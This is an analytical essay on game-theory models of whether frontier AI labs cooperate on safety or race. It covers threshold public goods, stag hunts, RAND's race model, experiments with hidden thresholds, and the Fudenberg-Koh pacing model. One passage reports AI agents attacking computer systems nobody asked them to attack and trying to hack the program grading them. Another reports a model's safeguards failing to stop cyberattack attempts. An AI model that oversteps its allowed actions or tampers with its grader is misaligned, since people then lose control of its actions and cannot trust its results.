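Biologists and philosophers have used the same formula to study how cooperation spreads through a population by imitation. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, had climate agreements in mind. In their model, chance sorts the members of a large population into groups of N. Each member starts with an endowment b, and those who cooperate give up a fraction c of it. If a group has fewer than M cooperators, its members risk losing their endowments with probability r. The average advantage of cooperating over not cooperating is

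b × [Γ(x) × r − c],

where x is the share of cooperators in the population and Γ(x) is the chance of being pivotal. This is the pressure formula again, with r in the role of dependence and x in the role of p.

Members tend to copy whoever is doing better. If the cost is small enough relative to the risk, there are two mixed equilibria, and as in the five-lab example, the lower one is a barrier and the upper one is stable. Santos and Pacheco found that a higher critical mass raises both. For example, in groups of six where the cost is 15 per cent of the risk, a critical mass of two puts the barrier at about 3 per cent of the population, and cooperation settles at 51 per cent. With a critical mass of five, the barrier is at 49 per cent and cooperation settles at 97 per cent. A higher critical mass therefore produces more cooperation if the population gets past the barrier, but makes the barrier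 much harder to pass.

Santos and Pacheco remark that rational players would refuse to cooperate in a single round, because defectors always do better than cooperators in the same group. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. When exactly three of the five labs join, the two that stay out do better than the three that join. But if one of the three left, it would not get what those two have now, because its departure would ruin all five. It would have a reason to leave only if it cared more about its rank among the labs than about how well it did.

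In a population of 50 with high risk, they found that cooperators prevail most of the time, wherever the population starts. Members occasionally make mistakes, and a run of mistakes that happen to favor cooperation can carry the population over the barrier. The result is less encouraging for frontier AI labs because they have no other group to copy, whereas the 50 members can copy successful groups.

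LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, applied a version of this model to AI ethics guidelines. Its players are individual researchers, who belong to groups such as laboratories and university departments and can either follow a proposed norm or ignore it. Five parameters describe their situation:

- the size of each group, N;
- the perceived risk that something bad happens if cooperation fails, r;
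- the perceived magnitude of the harm, m, as a fraction of the endowment;
- the cost of cooperating, c, also as a fraction of the endowment;
- the fraction of the group that must cooperate, p*.

A researcher with an endowment of 1 who ignores the norm gets 1 if enough colleagues follow it and 1 − r × m if too few do. A researcher who follows it gets c less in either case. The product r × m is the expected share of success that the group loses when cooperation fails, which is what d measures. A one-in-ten chance of losing everything therefore has the same effect as the certain loss of a tenth.

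LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 in groups of up to 20 and found four types of outcome. In the first, the only stable state is everyone ignoring the norm. In the second and third, a mixture of followers and non-followers is also stable. The population spends most of its time close to the state where everyone ignores the norm in the second type, and close to the mixture in the third. In the fourth type, which is rare, the only stable state is everyone following the norm.

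Cooperation became more likely as r × m rose and less likely as the cost rose, although even a low cost did not guarantee it. It was also more likely in smaller groups, because each member's chance of being pivotal can be higher there. Under the pivotality formula, if half the group must cooperate, that chance is at most 0.44 in a group of 4 and 0.18 in a group of 20.

A lower critical fraction also generally helped. This is compatible with the finding that the average chance of being pivotal is 1/N whatever the threshold, because the threshold still determines where the pressure to cooperate falls. A low threshold puts it where few people cooperate yet, which is where a new norm has to start. If the threshold is high, the pressure falls where most people already cooperate, and the population may never get there.

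Their main practical advice is to seek cooperation in small, decentralised groups. This works for norms whose success or failure in each group affects only that group, as in the model. Rival labs can't follow this advice if they all face the same catastrophe, because splitting five labs into a group of two and a group of three would not give each group a separate disaster to avert.

In the model, labs' decisions also depend on the risk they perceive. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the consequences may do less harm than understating them, because failing to cooperate when it matters is worse than cooperating unnecessarily. But raising perceived risk has a limited effect when there is a threshold. If each lab expects the others to join with a probability of 0.1, convincing all of them that d is 1 raises the gain from joining to 4.9, still far below the cost of 25. To have reason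 to join, each lab would also have to think the others more likely to do so.

In both of these models, falling just short of the target is as bad as making no effort. *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) let the risk fall as contributions approached the target and varied how abruptly it fell. Players occupied a grid, belonged to overlapping groups of five, and copied successful neighbours. When the target required three cooperators out of five, a steeper risk curve generally led to more cooperation. When it required all five, the steepest curve led to universal defection, while an intermediate one allowed cooperators to take over.

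The steepness parameter also changes how much the group depends on cooperating, so part of the result may be an effect of dependence. With the flattest curve and a target of three, a group with no cooperators faces a risk of only about 25 per cent. The comparison between the intermediate and steepest curves is less affected by this problem when all five must cooperate, because a group with no cooperators then faces a risk of almost 100 per cent under both. With four cooperators, the risk is 38 per cent under the intermediate curve and nearly 100 per cent under the steepest. A sharp threshold can thus help when only a bare majority must cooperate, but do harm when everyone must.

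### The AI race as a stag hunt

A more optimistic argument is that the AI race is a stag hunt. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. If the AI race has this structure, each lab will slow down without being forced to if it is confident enough that the others will too.

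The usual case for racing instead assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each side whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out these payoffs and disputes them, partly by arguing that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Two labs can each build a superintelligent AI or pause. If both pause, both get 0. If one lab builds, it loses control of its AI with probability q, and both labs then lose D. If it keeps control, it gains W and the other lab loses L. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first lab's AI affects the payoffs.

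If the other lab pauses, building has an expected value of (1 − q) × W − q × D, which is worse than pausing when q is greater than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as winning would be good, that threshold is 5 per cent. If the other lab builds, pausing doesn't make the other lab's AI any safer, so it is better to build and have an even chance of winning. In this example, the game is therefore a stag hunt when q is above 5 per cent and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below.

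This is a strong reply to the claim that labs will race however dangerous they think racing is. A lab that put the risk of a catastrophe this bad at 10 per cent would want to pause if its rival paused. The harm from losing the race, L, doesn't affect this, because it doesn't appear in W/(W + D).

But a stag hunt can still end in a race, and L affects how likely that is. Let W and L both be 1 and D be 19. If q is 6 per cent, a lab should pause only if it is at least 82 per cent sure that the other will too. If q is 10 per cent, 47 per cent is enough. If q stays at 10 per cent but losing the race is three times as bad, so that L is 3, the required confidence rises to 64 per cent. A lab that greatly fears losing to its rival might therefore race even though both labs would prefer to pause together.

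Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of two states. It includes the leader's advantage in capability, the value of winning, the uncertainty of the race, and the cost of losing control, C, measured against a safe win worth 1. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Depending on the numbers, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

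- in Preemption, both race;
- in Trust, both would pause if they were confident that the other would, which makes it a stag hunt;
- in Safe Harmony, both pause;
- in Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe (C) has to be for the states to pause. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they illustrate, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. This fits the idea that greater need makes selfish players more willing to contribute, and here it does so without a critical mass of several players.

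The last step depends on what Roussel and colleagues mean by a pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and slows down, but it can still win. With the same numbers, a state that pauses against an equally capable rival that races still wins 18 per cent of the time, always safely. Pausing alone therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe. If a pause meant stopping completely, a state that paused alone would only let its rival win, so it would not pause while the other raced, whatever the value of C. Safe Harmony would then disappear, though the stag hunt would remain.

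*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains the argument for general readers. A nuclear weapon mainly harms the enemy, but an AI that escapes control also threatens its developer, so a state may want to pause for its own sake. The essay cites surveys, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. Even if they changed their minds, it adds, problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause.

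Going from two players to five matters more. Two players have an easier problem even without a threshold. If the five-lab example had only two labs, each would gain half of a linear good by contributing, or 50 when d is 1, and both would contribute. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional players would shrink the range in which pausing is rational. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that more labs lead to more racing. In the simple model with q at 10 per cent, a lab with one rival has to be 47 per cent sure that the rival will pause, while a lab with four rivals, each deciding independently, has to be about 82 per cent sure that each will pause.

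With five labs, the stag-hunt argument also differs from the idea of a critical mass. In the simple model, a single lab that builds is enough to cause a catastrophe, so safety requires every lab to pause, which means T = 5 when there are five labs. All five pausing is then an equilibrium, because no lab wants to be the only one that builds. But to reach it, the labs have to get past a barrier at p = 0.71, compared with 0.29 when three labs are enough.

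With T = 3, the game isn't a stag hunt in the strict sense, because a lab that expects three others to join would rather stay out. Some researchers use the name more loosely. *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, for example, applies it to any game in which the good requires some minimum number of cooperators above one. The distinction affects what labs would need from an agreement. If all five must slow down, each mainly needs assurance that the others will keep their word. If three are enough, the labs also have to agree on which three will slow down, and some may be better suited to it than others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, gives the leading lab a different role from the labs behind it.

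## The view that safety effort adds up gradually, or that no one knows the threshold

Many safety measures don't seem to need a minimum number of labs. If one lab publishes a method for detecting deception in its models, the others can use it the next day, whether or not any other lab publishes. A report of an accident may save one competitor from the same mistake, and a second report may save another. Each extra euro spent on resilience, such as staff and spare capacity kept ready for an emergency, limits the damage a little further. On this view, each lab that contributes lowers the risk for everyone by a similar amount.

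In the five-lab example, a lab that contributes to a linear good gives up 25 and gets back only 20, no matter how many others contribute, while its rivals gain a total of 80. If all five contribute, each ends up with 75, but any one of them could get 80 by dropping out.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this reasoning to emergencies. The leading labs have published policies that commit them to testing models for dangerous capabilities and holding back any model that lacks the required safeguards. Mengesha objects that these policies concentrate on prevention, which will sometimes fail. Even prevention that is 99 per cent reliable has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent trials. Preparing for failures benefits many people a little, while the burden falls on the few companies that must slow development, limit releases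 or pay for standby capacity. Labs also have a private reason to keep their emergency plans vague, because a precise commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors.

Mengesha proposes a registry in which labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. Partial participation would help, since each plan makes one more organisation's reaction predictable. But the benefit may not be linear. If plans are useful mainly because organisations can compare them in pairs, the second participant adds one possible comparison and the fifth adds four, so later entrants add more than early ones.

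Blomquist and colleagues use the term "aggregate efforts" for goods that depend on cumulative work by many contributors. Their example is the joint development of standards for assessing AI safety, which they compare to the regulation of ozone-destroying chemicals. But contributions can add up without the benefit rising in proportion. For example, five labs could each write a fifth of a testing standard that nobody can use until it is finished.

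The size of the risks also affects whether separate precautions add up. Suppose that each of five careless labs has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and that a careful lab has none. The total risk is 9.6 per cent. The first lab to become careful lowers it by 1.8 percentage points and the last by 2, so the good is almost linear. If each careless lab instead has a 50 per cent chance, the first lab to become careful lowers the total only from 97 to 94 per cent, while the last lowers it from 50 per cent to zero.

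The linear model therefore fits this kind of risk best when the danger is small, but dependence is then small too. With a 2 per cent risk per lab, d is about 0.1, and a lab that values full success at 100 gains only about 2 from its own precautions.

### RAND's model of the race

A model also doesn't have to treat safety as linear to predict that everyone will race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe a game between two countries. They assume that exactly one of the countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

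Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing what the other has chosen. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

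By accelerating while the other country does not, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B), but it also brings on the cost. Accelerating is therefore better whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it becomes a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 16 before the cost.

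| What the countries do | Payoffs when c = 10 | Payoffs when c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, a country gains 6 by breaking away from joint restraint. When c is 30, it loses 14.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that one accelerating country causes the whole cost and a second adds nothing. This makes safety a step-level good that requires both countries to hold back. A country whose rival is already accelerating can't make anyone safer by holding back, so it always accelerates too. The prisoner's dilemma arises because being first can be worth more to a country than everything it would save by holding back when it is pivotal. If contributing cost more than 100, a lab in the five-lab example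 would likewise refuse, even when it was certain to be pivotal.

Abraham and colleagues mention that a second accelerating country might add to the danger, but they leave that case to later work. Suppose each country that accelerates imposes half of c on both countries. With the numbers above, a country then gains 16 by accelerating and loses c/2, whatever the other does. If c is 30, accelerating leaves it ahead by 1, so gradual risk turns RAND's coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 32, each country does better to hold back even if the other accelerates, which never happens in RAND's version. If there were five racers, each imposing a fifth of c on all of them and still gaining 16 by accelerating, c would have to exceed 80 for holding back to be the better choice.

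In a second version of the model, the race lasts for many rounds, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. The countries can then threaten to accelerate permanently if either breaks an agreement. If both strategies earn the same returns while the race goes on, the threat sustains restraint when

c > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B).

If c is 10, restraint can therefore last as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below 62.5 per cent, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The condition is harder to meet if the country that accelerates also earns more in the meantime, as a lab might by releasing better products. Abraham and colleagues add that such threats work only if each side can detect when the other has accelerated.

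The players in this model are countries that direct their companies, so the model applies to labs only if labs face similar payoffs. It also assumes that both sides agree about the risk. If one side puts c at 10 and the other puts it at 30, the first will accelerate, and the second will follow if it expects this.

### When nobody knows the threshold

A stronger argument against relying on a critical mass is that, even if a threshold exists, labs that don't know where it is have the same incentives as labs facing a linear good.

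Suppose a lab knows that k others will join. It is pivotal only if the threshold, T, is exactly k + 1, so it gains

d × B × (chance that T = k + 1).

Now let T be equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N. With n contributors, the chance of success is n/N, because n of the N possible thresholds are no higher than n. One more contributor raises the chance to (n + 1)/N, so each lab adds 1/N to the chance of success, just as it would add 1/N of a linear good.

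A lab that knows the threshold can find out whether it is pivotal by talking to its rivals. Talking doesn't help when the threshold is unknown, because even binding promises from all the other labs would leave the gain at 20.

The effect depends on how uncertain the labs are about the threshold. The table shows what a lab in the five-lab example gains by joining, before subtracting the cost of 25.

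| Other labs that join | T is known to be 3 | T is 2, 3 or 4 | T is anything from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 33 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 33 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When the threshold T could be anything from 1 to 5, no lab joins. When T is 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, there is an equilibrium in which four labs join, one more than when they know that T is 3. This equilibrium is also easier to reach, because once one lab has committed, a second gains 33 by joining even if it expects no others to follow, and the same is then true of a third and a fourth. If T is known to be 3, the second lab joins only if it trusts a third to join too.

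This advantage disappears if the labs must guess what the others will do. If each of the others joins with probability 0.5, a lab gains 29 on average when T could be 2, 3 or 4, and 37.5 when it knows that T is 3.

In general, if T is equally likely to be any of W neighbouring values, the chance of being pivotal is worth d × B / W to a lab. This exceeds the cost c when W is less than d × B / c, which is 4 in the example when d is 1. When d is 0.5, the limit is 2, so a lab has nothing to gain from contributing even if only two thresholds are equally likely. Labs that depend heavily on a good can therefore have reason to contribute despite more uncertainty about how many labs it needs.

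More uncertainty can increase contributions if success is valuable enough. Suppose success is worth 150 to each lab instead of 100. If T could be anything from 1 to 5, each lab gains 30 by joining, whatever the others do, so all five join. If they knew that T was 3, only three would. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, proved that, for a large class of probability distributions, greater uncertainty raises equilibrium contributions when the good is valuable enough and lowers them otherwise. In McBride's experiment, however, behaviour fitted the predictions only moderately well.

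Labs may have a rough idea of the threshold. If they give T = 3 a probability of 40 per cent, T = 2 and T = 4 20 per cent each, and T = 1 and T = 5 10 per cent each, a lab that expects two others to join gains 40 by joining. Three labs can then sustain cooperation, with a 70 per cent chance of success. A threshold good therefore behaves like a linear one only when labs know almost nothing about the threshold. But labs may also doubt that all five would be enough, since other developers could cause the same disaster. If every T from 1 to 10 were equally likely, the gain from joining would be only 10.

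### Experiments with hidden thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten play a game in which everyone lost money if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups contributed an average of 151 units when they knew the threshold was 150, but only 77 when they knew just that it lay somewhere in a wide range.

Groups that knew the threshold, but not exactly how much they would lose by missing it, still cooperated well. The five-lab example suggests why. If each lab would lose either 50 or 150 in a disaster, with equal probability, a pivotal lab still avoids an average loss of 100 by joining. Uncertainty about the threshold, by contrast, makes each lab less likely to be pivotal. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but these results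 support only the claim about location.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range in a larger experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They divided 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at 1 euro each. Every contributed chip paid each group member 5 cents, and each member lost 15 euros if the group's total fell short of the threshold.

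The students needed some of the expensive chips to reach the threshold. Each expensive chip returned 5 cents to its buyer, so its net cost was 95 cents. It also raised the chance of avoiding the loss. If the range was 10 chips wide, one more chip within it raised that chance by a tenth, which was worth 1.50 euros. Dividing the 15-euro loss by the 95-cent net cost gives 15.8, so self-interested players could sustain full cooperation only if the range was narrower than 15.8 chips. Before deciding, all players made non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give.

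| Threshold | Value of one more chip within the range | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 15 euros for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 1.50 euros | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0.75 euros | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0.50 euros | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0.15 euros | 0 of 10 | 18% |

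Behaviour changed sharply between the second and third rows, as the theory predicts. The six groups that fell short of 155 in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. In the third and fourth rows, every group suffered the loss. Players still contributed some chips, but in the widest range most gave either nothing or ten, the number they could buy cheaply.

A later experiment in Vienna found no such collapse. Groups of ten played a similar game, again after announcing their intentions. When the threshold was known to be 150, six out of ten groups succeeded. The average chance of success was 74 per cent when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, and 50 per cent when it lay between 100 and 200. Neither differed significantly from the result with a known threshold.

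Part of the disagreement may come from prices. The expensive units cost only 50 cents in Vienna, which moves the dividing line from 15.8 to about 33. Cooperation is then theoretically possible when the range is 20 units wide but not when it is 100 wide, yet the Vienna players contributed even at 100. The Vienna researchers say their players mostly kept their pledges. Those in Magdeburg had played five practice rounds and may have learned to expect broken promises. If this explanation is right, cooperation under an unknown threshold depends a good deal on whether the players have let each other down before.

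The Vienna researchers also ran a weakest-link version, in which each member had to reach the threshold individually. When players knew that each of them had to give 15 units, nine groups out of ten succeeded. The average chance of success fell to 46 per cent when the requirement was somewhere between 14 and 16 units, and to 15 per cent when it was between 10 and 20. Average contributions hardly changed, but a few players gave little or nothing, and the others could not make up for them. People drafting a safety agreement that needs every lab to meet a minimum standard therefore have particular reason to state that standard exactly.

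Players in all these games knew how likely each possible threshold was. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* reports experiments in which some groups knew neither the threshold nor the probability of its possible values, and the harm from uncertainty was particularly severe in those groups. Labs are in a similar position, since nobody knows the range in which their threshold lies.

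### Making contributions pay

The first lab to contribute to a linear good always achieves something, whereas a lone contribution towards a threshold of three is wasted. In the five-lab example, the first contributor to a linear good ends up 5 worse off, instead of 25. It may contribute anyway if it cares slightly about the other labs. Its four rivals gain 80 in total, which outweighs its loss of 5 if it gives their benefits more than a sixteenth of the weight of its own. A lab that also counts benefits to the public has a stronger reason to contribute.

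This reassurance only partly applies when a threshold exists but is unknown. If T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, a lab that contributes alone has a four-in-five chance of achieving nothing. The average gain is the same as with a linear good, but a lab that has to justify its spending to investors may care about that risk.

Private benefits could also cover the missing 5. A lab might attract customers or staff through a reputation for safety, or reduce the damages it expects to pay in court. With a linear good, a private benefit worth 6 would make every lab contribute, whether or not it trusted the others. But at a dependence of 0.5, the shortfall would be 15.

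Labs gain more from some kinds of safety work than from others. Blomquist and colleagues say that reliability improvements and technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, are closely tied to capabilities. They contrast these with testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms, which labs can develop without making their models more capable. The shortage of contributions should therefore be greatest in this second group.

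Mengesha suggests that governments could also offer lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts to companies with good emergency plans. Mengesha also suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. But rewards depend on what outsiders can see, and Mengesha warns that companies may file detailed plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Blomquist and colleagues raise a related concern about "safety-washing", in which developers present advances in capability as safety work.

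When the obstacle is an unknown threshold, research might narrow the range of possible values. In the five-lab example, ruling out one of five possible thresholds raises the gain from 20 to 25, which only breaks even, while ruling out two raises it to 33. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such information helps when it arrives late. They gave 240 people 40 dollars each and put them in groups of six. Each player could contribute up to 4 dollars in each of ten rounds, and if the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

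When groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, nine out of ten reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 0 and 240 dollars, three out of ten contributed at least 120. Two other sets of groups started with the same wide range but received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Four out of ten groups contributed at least 120 dollars when the new range was 84 to 156 dollars, and seven out of ten did when it was 108 to 132. The rise from three groups to seven could be due to chance, but contributions were clearly higher after the narrower warning than without one. Only two of the groups that received the narrower warning gave the 132 dollars that would have made them completely safe.

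The groups without a warning gave 101 dollars on average, although Hurlstone and colleagues calculated a self-interested equilibrium of only about 11 dollars. People in these experiments are evidently more cooperative than the theory assumes. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, so a credible warning that a threshold exists may be useful even if nobody knows where it is.

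Labs or regulators can also create a threshold where none exists. An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make the same pledge. Suppose five labs face a linear good and are offered a contract that takes effect once three have signed. If exactly three sign, each gets a benefit of 60 and contributes 25, for a net gain of 35. If one of them withdraws, the contract lapses and all five labs get nothing. Each signatory is therefore pivotal, although the good itself is linear. The two labs that don't sign get 60 without contributing. Requiring all five signatures would prevent this free riding and give each lab 75 if all signed, but it would also let any one lab block the agreement.

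The labs know the threshold in such a contract because they choose it, so they don't have to discover how many of them safety really requires. Penalties for staying outside can also help deter free riding. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such measures when a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter it, citing the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and uses trade restrictions for enforcement. For a linear good in the five-lab example, a penalty only slightly above 5 would be enough.

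## The view that safety depends on which labs take part, not how many

Suppose four out of five labs agree to slow down. If the fifth has the second-best model in the world, dangerous capabilities will arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. If it is a year behind, its absence may make no difference for months, although the number of participating labs is the same. Counting contributors is just as misleading for research, because a single lab that publishes a good safety method can help all five, even if the other four are free riders.

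In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) apply the first half of this argument to the American proposals for a slowdown. Not every frontier lab supports these proposals, and Leicht and Singer expect almost as much risk to remain if even one major developer stays out.

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives some idea of what one lab can do if it does not take part. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by a British and an American government testing body, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one attempt out of ten, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert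 about 20 hours. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can go to a lab that provides it, even if the other labs refuse. But with their safeguards switched off, the best American models completed the same attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. A lab that does not take part and has a weaker model therefore undoes only part of what the other labs' safeguards achieve.

### Five measures

Whether one lab can spoil a measure, or provide it alone, depends on the measure.

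| Measure | How contributions combine | Labs that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the frontier | Weakest-link, among labs near the front | The leader and its closest rivals |
| Protecting weights from theft | Weakest-link, among labs with similarly capable models | The least secure lab with a dangerous model |
| Publishing safety research | Best-shot for a single problem, additive across problems | Labs with the best methods |
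| Reporting incidents | Additive, but similar reports add less and less | Labs whose models fail in new ways first |
| Agreeing a testing standard | Best-shot for writing it, critical mass or weakest-link for following it | Labs whose example others would follow |

The most capable lab determines where the frontier is. When several labs are close together, the one that holds back least sets the pace, and the others can't make up for it by stopping for longer. The smallest contribution therefore determines the result, as in a weakest-link public good, but only among labs that could soon take the lead. A lab with an old model can work at full speed for months without moving the frontier.

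A thief who wants a powerful model needs only one copy. If four labs guard their models closely and a fifth keeps an equally capable one on an ordinary server, the thief will go to the fifth. Rivals can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers, and this too requires only one poorly defended model that is good enough. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports a claim by the American lab Anthropic that Chinese companies are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

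Unlike slowing down, protecting its weights benefits a lab a lot even if it acts alone, since the weights are its main product. The benefit to everyone else doesn't last long, however, because a thief has little reason to steal a guarded model once an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can do everything the guarded one can. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months that year.

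In safety research, the best contribution to a given problem may be the only one needed. If one lab publishes a reliable way to detect deception in models, a second lab's slightly worse method adds little. If the second lab works on a different problem, both contributions count. But a published method protects people only when labs use it. If a single uncontrolled model could harm everyone, every lab with a sufficiently capable model has to adopt the method, and the lab that published it can't make the others do so.

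Every incident report adds something, but the first report of a new kind of failure is worth more than the tenth. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them. Amodei urges every frontier lab to act as if this had happened to it. A lab with weaker models might not have had such an incident to report for another year, which makes leading labs' reports especially valuable.

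A testing standard needs different contributions at different stages. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. One competent group could write good tests. Getting labs to use them may require a critical mass, since customers and regulators might start to expect the tests once most leading labs accept them. But if the tests are meant to catch a danger that a single model could cause, they have to cover every model capable of causing it.

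Only the last of these measures has an obvious role for a critical number of participating labs, and even there some labs' participation matters more than others'.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study how leaders and followers differ. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. Safety research and institutions, which determine how capable AI can become without danger, advance at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh call this moving limit the safety threshold, which is a level of capability rather than a number of labs.

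There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this chance may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

Development itself costs nothing in the model. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a proportional rate α and fall with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that raises its capability by 0.1 while its rival's stays the same earns about 22 per cent more, and the rival earns about 10 per cent less.

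Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides when to stop and wait. Once the firms are level, they race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. They pause if they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it, because waiting would then take too long to be worthwhile.

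Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk of disaster per unit of time that would lower the payoff of racing from the threshold by as much as the actual risk does.

| Effective hazard | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Patterns that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
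| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The cutoffs are easiest to explain when the hazard above the threshold is constant. If both firms race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. When the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth more than the safety. Either firm would then stop joint pacing, even knowing that its rival would respond by racing.

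The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival keeps advancing, so the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth, or 1 in the example. The leader slows down alone only if the hazard is greater than this loss.

Between the cutoffs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. If the leader slows down and its rival also chooses pacing after catching up, both are permanently safe. If the rival will keep racing regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down until the rival catches up, compared with 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but a leader will race if it expects to face such a rival.

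A greater hazard, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, both firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. If safety starts far behind, the leader never stops to wait, even in the pacing pattern.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm can see how capable the other is. They then add a delay, L, between developing a model internally and releasing it. The model affects profits and risk only on release, and the rival learns of it only then. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

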